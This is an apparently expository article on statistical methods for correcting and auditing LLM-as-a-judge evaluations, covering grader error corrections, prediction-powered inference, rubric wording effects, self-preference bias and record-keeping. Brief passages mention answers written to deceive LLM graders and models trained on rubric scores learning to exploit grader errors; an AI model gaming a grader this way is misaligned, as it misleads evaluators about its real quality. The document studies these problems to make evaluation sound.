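J is the denominator of this correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM graders.

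Suppose the grader recognizes right answers equally well from two models, but model B's wrong answers are more convincing than model A's:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed pass rate | 70% | 72% |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Calculation | (0.70 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.75 | (0.72 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.32 / 0.55 |
| Corrected pass rate | 67% | 58% |

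The ranking reverses. Out of every 100 answers, about 7 of A's 70 passes are false, compared with about 17 of B's 72.

Such differences between models are realistic. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used accurate models to grade others and found that each one overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same developer or family. A grader that would have made the same mistake as the tested model accepts the wrong answer. Graders also underrated models more accurate than themselves.

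The evaluator therefore needs separate error rates for each model. If the evaluator used A's rates for both models in the example, B would get $0.52/0.75$, or 69%, and would still be ahead. Using the same rates for both models divides the observed gap by J, which can widen a false gap but never reverse it.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found this problem in real data. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the grader, the raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Applying the same correction to both models put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The grader's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so its verdicts on Gemma were barely better than chance. Fiedler recommends reporting each model's J with its confidence interval,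 and the difference in J between models. If J is low or differs much between models, the evaluator should make a weaker claim instead of looking for a formula that gives a better result.

How the evaluator chooses answers to label also affects the estimated error rates. If the evaluator labels 100 answers that the grader passed and 100 that it failed from model A, the specificity will appear to be 90% instead of 80%, because rejected answers are overrepresented and most of them are wrong. The evaluator can correct this by weighting each group by its true share of the answers, or avoid it by choosing answers at random. Borderline answers added to look for errors should be left out of the calculation.

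### How certain the correction is

The sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from a limited number of labels. If people labelled $m_1$ right answers and $m_0$ wrong ones, and the grader alone scored $n$ others, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(s+c-1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \theta^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{c(1-c)}{m_0}\right]$$

The three terms in the brackets come from the limited size of the test set and the uncertainty in the grader's sensitivity and specificity. Grading more answers shrinks only the test-set term. Dividing by $J^2$ makes all three terms larger, so the corrected score is very uncertain when the grader is weak.

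With 1,000 graded answers per model and another 200 that people also labelled, the 95% margin of error is about 6.6 points for model A and 10.3 for model B. The corrected difference between them is 8.5 points, which is smaller than its margin of error of 12.3 points. The corrected scores favour A, but there are too few labels to show that it is better. An interval that ignored the grader's errors would be only 2.8 points either way for A and would not include its corrected score of 67%.

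In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels give an interval less than ten points wide, but the corrected score is zero, so the lower half of the interval is cut off. If the same grader passed 70% of answers, the formula would give a width of about 16 points.

The correction can be useless when there are very few labels of one kind. In the recommender study, specificity for one dataset was estimated from the only three labelled items that were absent from the catalogue. Three of the four corrected rates for that dataset came out below zero.

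The evaluator can also estimate the interval by resampling. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of review comments on scientific papers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used these rates to correct its judgments on 65,704 pairs. They repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing a new sample of papers and new values for both error rates, and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. This method still assumes that GPT-5.4 was equally accurate on all the pairs.

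An interval also depends on which questions the score is meant to cover. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Intervals for the wider set are larger because another sample of questions might have been easier or harder. According to NIST's *New Report* (2026), two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider set. The margins above are for the wider set.

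### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, corrects the average score without estimating sensitivity or specificity. People label a random sample of answers, the grader scores the same sample, and the evaluator subtracts the grader's average error from its score on the rest:

$$\hat\theta = \hat p_{\text{rest}} - \left(\hat p_{\text{sample}} - \bar y_{\text{sample}}\right)$$

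Here $\hat p$ is the grader's pass rate and $\bar y$ is the human pass rate. Suppose the grader passes 70% of 1,000 unlabelled answers. On another 200 answers that people have labelled, the grader passes 71% and people pass 67%. The grader overstates the pass rate on the labelled answers by four points, so the corrected score is 70% minus four points, or 66%.

A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human pass rate and adjusts it by a fraction $\lambda$ of the difference between the grader's two rates:

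$$\hat\theta = \bar y_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\left(\hat p_{\text{rest}} - \hat p_{\text{sample}}\right)$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this is ordinary PPI, and with $\lambda = 0$ the grader has no influence. The evaluator chooses the $\lambda$ that minimizes the variance. For a poor grader, $\lambda$ is close to zero and the result stays close to the human pass rate. The earlier correction would instead divide by a small J.

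*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that PPI has a smaller variance than the sensitivity and specificity correction in large samples. The table applies the paper's formulas to models A and B, with 1,000 graded and 200 labelled answers for each. The entries are 95% margins in percentage points, and the last column treats the two models' results as independent.

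| Method | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±6.5 | ±6.8 | ±9.5 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | ±6.6 | ±10.3 | ±12.3 |
| PPI | ±5.2 | ±6.5 | ±8.3 |
| PPI++ | ±4.6 | ±5.7 | ±7.4 |

The true difference is 8.5 points, just large enough for either form of PPI to detect. Correcting for the grader's sensitivity and specificity does no better than using the 200 human labels alone, and for model B it does much worse. Lee and colleagues derive when their correction beats human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85%, even with unlimited graded answers and a model that is right half the time. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1 mini was on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

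PPI's own weakness is that its labelled sample must have the same mix of right and wrong answers as the rest, apart from chance. If people label 200 old answers, half of them right, and a new version of the model gets 80% right, the grader's average error will differ between the two sets and PPI will be biased. The sensitivity and specificity correction still works if the grader is as likely as before to mark a right answer wrong and a wrong answer right. An evaluator who can label a random sample of the current answers should use PPI++. The older correction makes sense if the labels come from an earlier batch and there is good reason to think that these two error rates haven't changed.

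Neither method reliably corrects the scores of a very poor grader. In Fiedler's biology case, correcting each model separately for sensitivity and specificity gave an interval from about −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model was better. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7 that excluded the true lead of 4.8.

### The UK AI Security Institute's framework

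Pass rates may not be enough when several graders score answers on a ten-point scale, because an evaluator may also want to know whether some graders are harsher or favour particular models. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, proposes a statistical framework that estimates the tested models' quality and the graders' biases together.

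In the simplest version, a person and an LLM grader score answers from models A and B. The framework assumes that each score reflects a hidden continuous value:

$$\phi = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot \text{grader} + \beta_2 \cdot \text{model}$$

The variable "grader" is +1 for the LLM and −1 for the person, and "model" is +1 for A and −1 for B. Cut-points divide the hidden scale into the ten possible scores, so the gaps between scores need not be equal. Fitting the equation to the data estimates $2\beta_1$, how much more generous the LLM grader is than the person, and $2\beta_2$, how much better A is than B. The method is Bayesian, so each estimate is a probability distribution over plausible values.

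This simple version assumes that the grader is equally generous to both models, which was not true in the example with different specificities. The evaluator can add a term for each combination of grader and model to show, for example, whether a grader favours models from its own family. Other terms can measure the effects of particular questions or answer length. With many graders, a hierarchical version estimates each one's harshness partly from others of the same type, which helps when some graders have scored few answers.

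The framework can also explain low agreement. Dubois and colleagues simulate new scores from the fitted equation and calculate Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement for any number of graders. Repeating this gives a range for alpha. In one example, alpha was below zero but rose substantially after they removed each grader's average harshness. The graders mostly disagreed about how generously to score, which an evaluator can correct. If they had disagreed at random about which answers were better, removing the averages would not have raised alpha.

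All of these examples use simulated data, including those in the 2026 conference version, *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They show that the method can find biases the researchers added to the data, but not how large such biases are in real graders. For a single grader with pass-or-fail verdicts, PPI is simpler and needs fewer assumptions. The framework is more useful when several people and models have graded overlapping sets of answers.

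### Errors in the human labels

The formulas above account for the limited number of human labels but assume that each label is correct. Suppose that people mislabel 5% of model A's right answers and 5% of its wrong ones, and that their mistakes are unrelated to the grader's. The grader's true specificity is 80%, but it would appear to be 73%, because some of the answers that people marked wrong were right and the grader correctly passed them. Correcting the score with the apparent error rates gives 65%, which is the share of answers people would pass, while the true share of right answers is 67%. PPI also gives 65%, and more labels would make this estimate more precise without removing the error.

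If the evaluator knows how often people err, the same algebra can correct their labels first. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the equations, which hold only if the grader's errors are independent of people's once the true answer is known. People's error rates are also estimates, so their uncertainty should widen the final interval. A simpler check is to calculate the corrected score separately from each labeller's original labels. If two labellers' labels give 63% and 68%, an interval of two points either way is too narrow.

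The independence requirement often fails. A wrong answer with a fluent explanation may convince both the labellers and the grader. If they all accept 10 such answers out of 100, they agree perfectly on those 10 and the score is ten points too high. These shared errors also make the grader's specificity look higher than it is. PPI does not correct for them because the labels match the grades, and a statistical model of the graders has no disagreement from which to detect them.

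Adding more LLM graders does not solve this, because they share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten graders. The correlations were stronger among the most accurate graders, even when they came from different developers. In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons between two systems, one looked significantly better only because the analysis treated the graders' errors as independent.

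Peng and colleagues describe the errors of three top graders on RuVerBench as highly individual. The graders' sets of errors overlapped by only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding records. But each grader was wrong on roughly 8% of the criteria in research reports, and independent errors at that rate would overlap by only about 4% to 8%, depending on how overlap is measured. A second grader could therefore catch many of the first one's mistakes, but the graders still shared far more errors than chance would produce.

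*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* lists four possible causes: literal reading, similar training, reluctance to give top marks, and conventions that people follow but the rubric doesn't state. Its data are not enough to distinguish them. Only the unstated conventions are easy to fix, because they can be written into the rubric.

To find a shared error, the evaluator needs evidence that neither the labellers nor the grader relied on. The evaluator could run the program to check code, or look up the original source to check a factual claim. The check must include some answers on which everyone agreed, because the usual practice is to recheck only disagreements. The evaluator can also plant known errors in good answers and see whether the labellers and the grader notice them. For example, the evaluator could change the corrected threshold from 0.0025 to 0.025 in a full-mark answer to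 the subgroup question.

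## When a high score does not mean a good answer

A bad answer can get a high score for two reasons. The grader may misapply a criterion, for example by accepting a confident sentence as the explanation that the criterion requires. Or the rubric may leave out what makes the answer bad, so the answer scores well even though the grader applies every criterion correctly. An answer to the subgroup question, for example, can misread the p-value and still get full marks because no criterion covers that mistake.

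If a grader misapplies criteria, its verdicts often change in response to something irrelevant, such as the order of the criteria. The evaluator can confirm this by making one such change, regrading the same answers and checking whether more verdicts change than in a rerun with nothing altered. This test misses consistent mistakes, so the evaluator still needs human labels. If the rubric is incomplete, people accept the verdicts but prefer answers with lower totals. To confirm this, experts can compare high-scoring answers without seeing the rubric or the scores. The evaluator can also compare the scores with a result outside the rubric, such as whether the advice worked. A better grader does not fix an incomplete rubric, because it only produces the wrong totals more reliably.

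### The wording and order of the rubric

A verdict should depend on what the rubric requires, not on how its author phrased it. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested this with graders that read a record of an AI agent's actions and decide whether the agent broke a written safety policy. They rewrote the policy by rearranging clauses, by replacing phrases such as "must not" with equivalents, and by moving the exceptions to the front. Three annotators certified that each rewrite kept the meaning. Because a grader may change its verdict even on an identical prompt, the researchers ran each prompt three times and subtracted that rate:

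$$\text{excess flips} = P(\text{verdict changes after a rewrite}) - P(\text{verdict changes on a rerun})$$

For four small commercial models, excess flips reached 9.1% of verdicts. Moving the exceptions caused the most flips for three of the four. Between 18% and 43% of all flips came from rewrites that kept the meaning, on cases that human labellers had found clear.

Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, nearly all in the expected direction, so the paper overstates its case when it concludes that graders cannot tell a cosmetic rewrite from a real change of policy. Cosmetic rewrites did not change the larger GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts beyond the baseline rate. Wording therefore seems to matter most for smaller, cheaper graders. A one-sentence criterion probably leaves less room for misreading than a policy with exceptions.

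The order of the criteria can also affect scores. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) reversed the order in one version of a rubric and paraphrased the criteria in another, with GPT-4o mini as the grader. Scores shifted more when the model read the rubric directly than when a program first turned it into a fixed scoring specification. The numbers on a scale affect scores too. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of a rubric's levels, kept their descriptions and converted the new scores back to the old scale. In all 35 combinations of grader and benchmark, the two versions agreed no better than two identical runs did. Yes-or-no criteria avoid this problem because they have no numbered levels.

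A grader can also give the rubric too little attention. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of HealthBench criteria and graded the same responses again. The verdict changed for only 17% of responses from Gemma and 32% from LLaMA. The paper counts every unchanged verdict as a mistake, which may overstate the problem. For example, a response that never mentions doctors fails both "recommends seeing a doctor" and "recommends against seeing a doctor". Adding "does not" to the criterion instead would avoid this, because exactly one version would then be true.

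### Length and the grader's own family

*SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, reports that graders comparing two answers favour longer ones. A rubric gives length less influence, since repeating a point earns nothing extra. Longer answers often contain more, so it is hard to tell whether a grader is rewarding length or content. To test this, the evaluator can add sentences that only repeat what an answer has already said, and check that no verdict changes. The review also reports that people can write answers to deceive LLM graders.

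Graders may also favour answers from their own model or family. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured this by having 12 models grade one another's work and their own. They looked at criteria that an answer had failed and calculated

$$\frac{\text{false-pass rate on the grader's own answers}}{\text{average false-pass rate on unrelated models' answers}}$$

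A ratio above 1 means the grader overrates its own answers more than it overrates other models' answers. On IFEval, where criteria are as simple as "no commas", 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two significantly so. On LiveCodeBench, where the grader had to decide whether a program would pass a given test, most ratios were significantly above 1, and GPT-5's was 20.

Some of that may be repeated error instead of favouritism, if GPT-5 misunderstands a problem the same way when it writes the code and when it grades it. Either would make GPT-5 a poor choice for grading its own work. GPT-5 was right on 97% of its verdicts overall, so it probably passed very few of the other models' failures, and dividing by that small rate gives a large ratio.

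No program can check whether answers meet HealthBench's criteria, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five graders from different model families as the standard. Self-preference distorted scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 scored its own answers about four points too high, while Llama 4 Maverick graded its own answers more harshly than other models' answers. Criteria that deduct points were especially prone to this bias, as were those about communication and emergency referrals. On IFEval, a panel of five graders reduced the bias but did not remove it. Disagreement between graders can also help identify the criteria most prone to bias.

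### What a reference answer can fix

A reference answer should reduce the biases that arise when the grader cannot identify the correct answer. Without one, a grader may rely on length or fluency, or repeat a related model's mistake. Results from the two coding and instruction benchmarks fit this explanation, because self-preference was much weaker when the grader could check the criterion by reading the answer than when it had to work out what a program does. Lin's graders, which had official exam answers, showed no preference for longer answers or for answers from their own model family. But neither result isolates the effect of the reference answer, because the tasks and graders differed in other ways.

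A reference answer is less likely to help with wording or order. The grader can use it to see what a correct answer contains, but not to decide how strictly to read "must explain" or whether an exception applies. If those are the problem, the evaluator needs clearer criteria and a test with paraphrases.

### What lawyers preferred and what their rubrics rewarded

*JudgmentBench* offers evidence that even a careful rubric can miss differences in quality. It uses 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, a collection by the legal AI company Harvey, with rubrics that legal experts wrote and other experts reviewed. For each task, 51 practising lawyers either scored three outputs with the rubric or compared them in pairs. Rankings based on the pooled comparisons had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, while those based on the pooled rubric scores had an average correlation of 0.150.

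Claude Opus 4.6 wrote every output, and its prompts set the intended order by asking for "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work in six respects: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance. This avoids circularity, because neither grading method is used to define quality. A lawyer with over 30 years of experience found the differences realistic, and GPT-5.4 preferred the higher of two neighbouring levels about two thirds of the time.

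Pooling makes the gap look much larger than it is for single judgments, where the figures were 67% and 54%. Each pair of levels received 17 comparisons per task on average. The majority of 17 independent judges is right 93% of the time if each judge is 67% accurate, but only 63% of the time if each is 54% accurate. The 0.908 therefore describes a large panel rather than a single expert.

The comparison is fair in that both methods had the same tasks, pool of lawyers and kinds of output. But the "excellent" output, which was supposed to be better, was also longer in 99.3% of pairs. To test the effect of length, the researchers had Claude rewrite the lower-quality output to be longer than the excellent one, and asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 such pairs. The excellent output's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

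They separated the two influences with a simple model, in which $L$ is the advantage from length and $Q$ the advantage from everything else:

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Solving gives $L = 13.3$ points and $Q = 7.0$, so length accounts for about 66% of the original advantage. Between outputs of equal length, the excellent one would win 57% of the time. That is close to the 54% for rubrics, but the lawyers did not rescore the new outputs with the rubric, so the effect of length on rubric scores is unknown. $L$ may not all be bias, because legal work that covers more exceptions is longer and may be better. Rewriting an output to reach a word count could also change its quality.

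Lawyers with four to seven years of practice agreed with the intended order in 74% of comparisons, but those with at least 20 years did so in only 56%. The senior group had only seven lawyers, so the difference could be due to chance, but it could also mean that the most experienced lawyers did not value what the prompts had added.

However, the rubrics missed some differences between levels. When two levels were compared on a single criterion, about three quarters of comparisons were ties. In a sample of 84 criteria, 80% matched one of the six respects, but mostly completeness, so the rubrics barely measured judgment or nuance. Lawyers who scored the same output also agreed only moderately (0.44), which suggests that some criteria were hard to apply.

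Comparing GPT-5.4's scores with the lawyers' helps tell the two faults apart. GPT-5.4 gave excellent outputs more positive points than intermediate ones (10.3 against 9.4) but also larger deductions (3.0 against 1.9), so the excellent outputs had a slightly lower average total. Ignoring deductions raised the share of tasks on which GPT-5.4 scored excellent outputs above intermediate ones from 37% to 83%, but raised the lawyers' share only from 57% to 63%. Both used the same rubric, so GPT-5.4 probably misapplied the penalties, while the lawyers' weak result has more to do with the criteria themselves.

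### Scores and sales

Another way to test a rubric is to compare its scores with what happened afterwards. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, using a Chinese matchmaking platform where consultants sell a service to parents seeking partners for their adult children. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60 conversations conducted by human consultants, rating each of seven qualities from 1 to 5. Twenty-five of the conversations had ended in a payment.

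| Quality | Correlation with payment |
|---|---|
| Finding out what the customer needs | 0.37 |
| Pacing | 0.35 |
| Remembering earlier parts of the conversation | 0.02 |
| Weighted total | 0.27 |

Only needs and pacing were still significantly correlated with payment after correction for testing seven qualities. The total score correlated less with payment than either did, apparently because it also counted qualities unrelated to payment. Giving pacing 40% of the weight and memory none raised the total's correlation to 0.35. The researchers had chosen those weights from an earlier pilot, but they compared several schemes on the same 60 conversations, so the gain may be smaller on new data. They also did not test whether the gap between the total and these two qualities could be due to chance, which is possible with only 60 conversations.

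Chen, Liu and colleagues attribute the near-zero correlation for memory to the rubric rather than the grader. The correlation alone cannot show this, because a grader that measured memory badly would produce the same result. People would have to score memory on the same conversations to settle the question. Payment is also a narrow standard, because a consultant can make a sale without giving the parents good advice.

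The pilot shows how such comparisons can mislead. Among its 14 conversations, those without a sale had a higher average score than those with one, 2.70 against 2.48. But human consultants made all three sales, while an AI agent that scored well on memory handled ten of the other eleven conversations. In the larger study, which included only human consultants, higher total scores were associated with more sales.

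### Why good and excellent answers get similar scores

A yes-or-no criterion separates two answers only if one meets it and the other doesn't. Criteria for basic requirements often separate poor answers from adequate ones, but they rarely separate good answers from excellent ones, because both usually meet them. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), a study of a Korean writing rubric, a criterion for appropriate register allowed 0 or 5 points, and 70 of 72 LLM ratings were 5, so it was almost no help in deciding which of two competent essays was better.

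The few remaining differences in scores are also less reliable. If a grader has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%, and half of the answers meet a criterion, only 6% of its fail verdicts are wrong. If 98% of the answers meet the criterion, the grader wrongly fails 4.9% of all answers and rightly fails 1.6%, so three quarters of its fail verdicts are wrong. Most of the variation in scores on that criterion then comes from the grader's mistakes, even though its sensitivity and specificity haven't changed.

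*JudgmentBench* provides only weak support for this pattern. The lawyers' average rubric scores were higher for the good output than the intermediate one on 60% of tasks, and higher for the excellent output than the good one on 53%, but with 30 tasks neither figure is clearly different from chance. None of the outputs was meant to be poor, and the lawyers' scores were not clustered near the maximum.

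Harder criteria help, but only to a limited extent. For example, the subgroup rubric could include a point for proposing to test whether the drug's effect differs between subgroups. But answers can be excellent in different ways, and a criterion based on one author's idea of excellence will penalize an equally good answer that takes a different approach.

### The CARMO theorem

Some researchers argue that the problem is not the choice of criteria but the use of any fixed set. Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, proposed having a language model write new criteria for every question, and proved a theorem to motivate this. Let $c_1, \dots, c_n$ be any finite set of criteria, each of which assigns a number to every possible pair of question and answer. Then some measure of true quality $R$ exists that varies between answers but has zero correlation with every weighted sum of the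 criteria. The best prediction of $R$ from the rubric is a constant, with an error as large as the variance of $R$:

$$\min_{\alpha, \beta} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\left(R - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i c_i - \beta\right)^2\right] = \text{Var}(R)$$

Suppose four answers are equally common, and answers 1 and 2 meet the only criterion. If the good answers are 1 and 3, half of the answers that meet the criterion are good, and so are half of those that don't, so the criterion gives no information about quality. In general, $n$ criteria span at most $n$ directions in the space of all possible scorings, and any direction at right angles to them can serve as $R$.

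The theorem assumes that the same criteria apply to every question, that the total is a weighted sum, and that there are many more possible answers than criteria. It proves only that a bad $R$ exists, and that $R$ may be a pattern nobody would call quality, so it does not show that a rubric for a single task will fail. For the nitrogen question, the criterion "gives zero as the total change" can capture correctness completely. A program could also combine verdicts without using a weighted sum, a case the theorem does not cover.

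The theorem also does not show that writing new criteria for each question avoids the problem. A system that writes criteria and then scores an answer still assigns one number to each pair of question and answer, as long as it gives the same result each time, so the theorem applies to that number too, with $n = 1$. Gupta and colleagues offer only an informal conjecture that adaptive criteria do better, and say that their theory does not refute fixed rubrics in practice. In their survey, Chen, Han and colleagues cite the theorem as a guarantee that fixed rubrics fail across tasks, which is a much stronger claim than the theorem proves.

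### Training on rubric scores

A developer can also use rubric scores to train a model, by making high-scoring answers more likely, but the score is then no longer an independent check. Training rewards vague explanations if the grader passes them, and it does not encourage honesty if the rubric leaves it out. In a common method, the model writes several answers to the same question and learns from those that score above the average. Once all the answers meet a criterion, that criterion no longer affects training, and the remaining score differences increasingly come from grader errors. Chen, Han and colleagues also describe how progress on easy criteria raises the total score and hides a lack of progress on hard ones.

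Training on rubric scores does not always have this effect. Gupta and colleagues used criteria written for each prompt to score answers from several models, then trained Mistral 7B to prefer the higher-scoring ones. On AlpacaEval 2, where an LLM grader compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent, the trained model won 21.1% of the time. Its win rate rose to 22.5% after an adjustment for length, so it was not winning just by writing more.

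This was a mild test, however, because Mistral learned from a fixed collection of answers written by other models and had little chance to find answers the grader would wrongly accept. A model that repeatedly writes new answers and has them scored gets many more chances. The final judge was also a language model, which may share some of the preferences of the model that scored the training data.

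### Remedies and their evidence

Hidden criteria can reveal whether a developer has tuned a model to the rubric. The evaluator writes more criteria than needed, publishes or trains on some of them, and keeps the rest private. If scores rise on the visible criteria but not on the hidden ones, the model has probably learned to satisfy the visible criteria without getting better at the task. Test questions are kept out of training data for the same reason, but that similarity is not direct evidence that hidden criteria work. The hidden criteria must cover different aspects of quality from the visible ones, because a model tuned to a visible criterion will also score higher on a paraphrase of it.

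New rubrics replace criteria that every answer now passes. Gupta and colleagues report that writing criteria for each question brought a small gain of 2.1% on RewardBench, a test of graders. But rubrics that GPT-4o wrote from the question alone made its grading worse on JudgeBench. During training, some developers add penalties when they notice a model exploiting the old rubric. In a benchmark, each new rubric requires regrading the old answers.

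Pairwise comparison makes most sense for the top answers, where rubric totals are least informative. The grader first uses the rubric to remove weak answers, then compares the rest directly. The evidence that this improves the ranking is mixed. In *JudgmentBench*, Claude Opus 4.8 followed the intended order in 89% of comparisons and 47% of rubric scorings, but always choosing the longer output would have matched that order 99% of the time. *SoK* reports that on US law exams, a grader that compared answers given the rubric did only as well as ordinary rubric scoring.

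Comparison also makes some biases worse. Pombal and colleagues found significantly stronger self-preference in pairwise comparison than in rubric grading, so the grader should not come from the same family as any finalist. Graders may also favour whichever answer comes first. *Open Rubric System* (2026) runs each comparison in both orders and declares a tie if the winner changes. Comparing every pair of five finalists this way takes 20 calls per question. The evaluator should check whether the longer answer nearly always wins.

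Of these remedies, only expert spot checks can reveal a quality nobody thought to put in the rubric. The sample should include many top-scoring answers, and the experts should give their preferences before they see the criteria. One expert per pair is not enough, because individual lawyers in *JudgmentBench* agreed with the majority of the other lawyers only 66% of the time. If each expert is right about two thirds of the time and they judge independently, the majority of three is right about 75% of the time and the majority of five about 80%. With a limited budget, it is therefore more useful to collect several opinions on a few close pairs than single opinions on many pairs.

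## Keeping results open to audit

Outsiders can repeat an evaluator's spot checks only if they have the model's answers, the rubric and the verdicts. Reproducing a multiple-choice score takes only the model's chosen letters and the answer key. Switching to open-ended answers therefore makes scores harder to reproduce, although it also makes them easier to understand.

### What an outsider can check in each format

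The model's answer letters and the answer key still give the same multiple-choice score years later, but they don't show why the model picked an option. A model that chose B on the subgroup question may understand false positives, or it may have ruled out the other three options.

A rubric lets a reader see that answer A scored 8 instead of 10 because it gave no corrected threshold, and argue that the threshold shouldn't matter. However, a language model gives the verdicts, and its developer may change or withdraw it.

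| Check | Multiple choice | Rubric with an LLM grader |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the score again | Exact | Exact, if the evaluator published every verdict |
| Grade the same responses again | Exact, once the letters are extracted | Verdicts may differ, or the grader may no longer exist |
| Ask the model the same questions again | Responses may differ | Responses and verdicts may both differ |
| See why an answer earned its score | Rarely possible | Possible for each criterion |

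Rubric grading is weakest when answers have to be regraded. Grading with a program avoids this problem, even if a model wrote the program from a rubric, but programs can't judge most long answers.

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights organization, tested whether language models steer home buyers by race. Its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) calls the possible withdrawal of the grading model a significant operational challenge, because the evaluation would stop working. NFHA also checked the raw data by hand and found invented content and faulty prompt templates, which the automated scoring had missed and which no one could have found from the total scores alone.

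### What to keep

To rerun and check a graded evaluation, an outsider needs the following:

| Item | What to include | What it lets an outsider check |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Exact wording, version and reference answers | Whether another answer is also correct |
| Responses | Full text, model version, provider, prompt and settings | Whether an answer deserved its score |
| Rubric | Version, full wording, points and pass mark | Whether the criteria fit the question |
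| Grader | Model version, provider, full prompt and settings | Whether a rerun gives the same verdicts |
| Verdicts | One per criterion, with evidence and a reason | Whether the grader misread something |
| Human labels | Each person's original labels and instructions | The grader's error rates and any correction |
| Code | The exact version used | The calculation of the final score |

Evaluators can easily publish only a kappa score and leave out the original human labels. Readers then can't recalculate the grader's sensitivity and specificity or see which criteria the labellers disagreed on.

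Much of this list matches *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the July 2026 guide for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It recommends that evaluators keep task logs, which record the tested model's work, and judge logs, which record the grader's. It also recommends recording the model version, the provider, the settings and the commit hash, which identifies the exact version of the code.

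The guide also recommends that evaluators label each run as a debugging, development or final run, and document the settings they tried and discarded. With graded answers, an evaluator can try several grading prompts and report only the one that gives a favoured model the best score, which even a complete record of the final run would not reveal.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), also recommends that evaluators report how much humans checked the automated scores and disclose any relationship with the developer of the tested model.

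### A complete record for one criterion

The following invented record covers one criterion of the subgroup rubric, applied to answer B.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Subgroup question, version 2, full text attached |
| Response | Answer B, full text attached, with the model version, prompt and settings that produced it |
| Rubric | Version 1.0, with pass mark 7 |
| Criterion | "Says that the investigators need new data before acting on the result." (+2) |
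| Grader | gpt-oss-120b, run on the evaluator's own computers from a stored copy |
| Prompt and settings | Grading prompt version 3, full text attached; temperature 0; whole rubric in one call |
| Verdict | Unmet, 0 points |
| Evidence | "A later trial could confirm the size of the benefit." |
| Reason | The answer recommends prescribing the drug now and mentions a trial only as a later step. |
| Repeat runs | Unmet in 5 of 5 |
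| Human labels | First labeller: met. Second labeller: unmet. Settled as unmet after rereading the criterion. |
| Code | Commit hash of the scoring program |

Temperature is the setting that controls how much randomness the model uses in choosing its words.

A reader who saw only "0 points" might suspect a mistake, since answer B does mention a later trial. According to the record, one labeller had the same thought, but the answer got 0 because of the words "before acting".

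When an answer leaves something out, such as any mention of new data, the grader has nothing to quote, and a reader must check the whole answer to confirm the verdict. The record therefore needs to include the full response as well as the quoted evidence.

### RULERS

RULERS, the system in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, produces records of this kind automatically. A language model turns a written rubric into a checklist of 20 items, with descriptions of the score levels and rules for what counts as evidence. A program saves the checklist and computes its hash, a short string that would almost certainly change if anyone edited even one character. The grader uses the same checklist for every answer.

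RULERS has the grader score each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and cite evidence. The grader quotes a sentence for an item about the writer's claim and cites a paragraph for one about organization. For overall flow, it writes a short description with supporting quotations. When no short quotation could justify a verdict, RULERS lowers the stated confidence or marks the answer for human review. A program checks that each quotation appears in the cited place.

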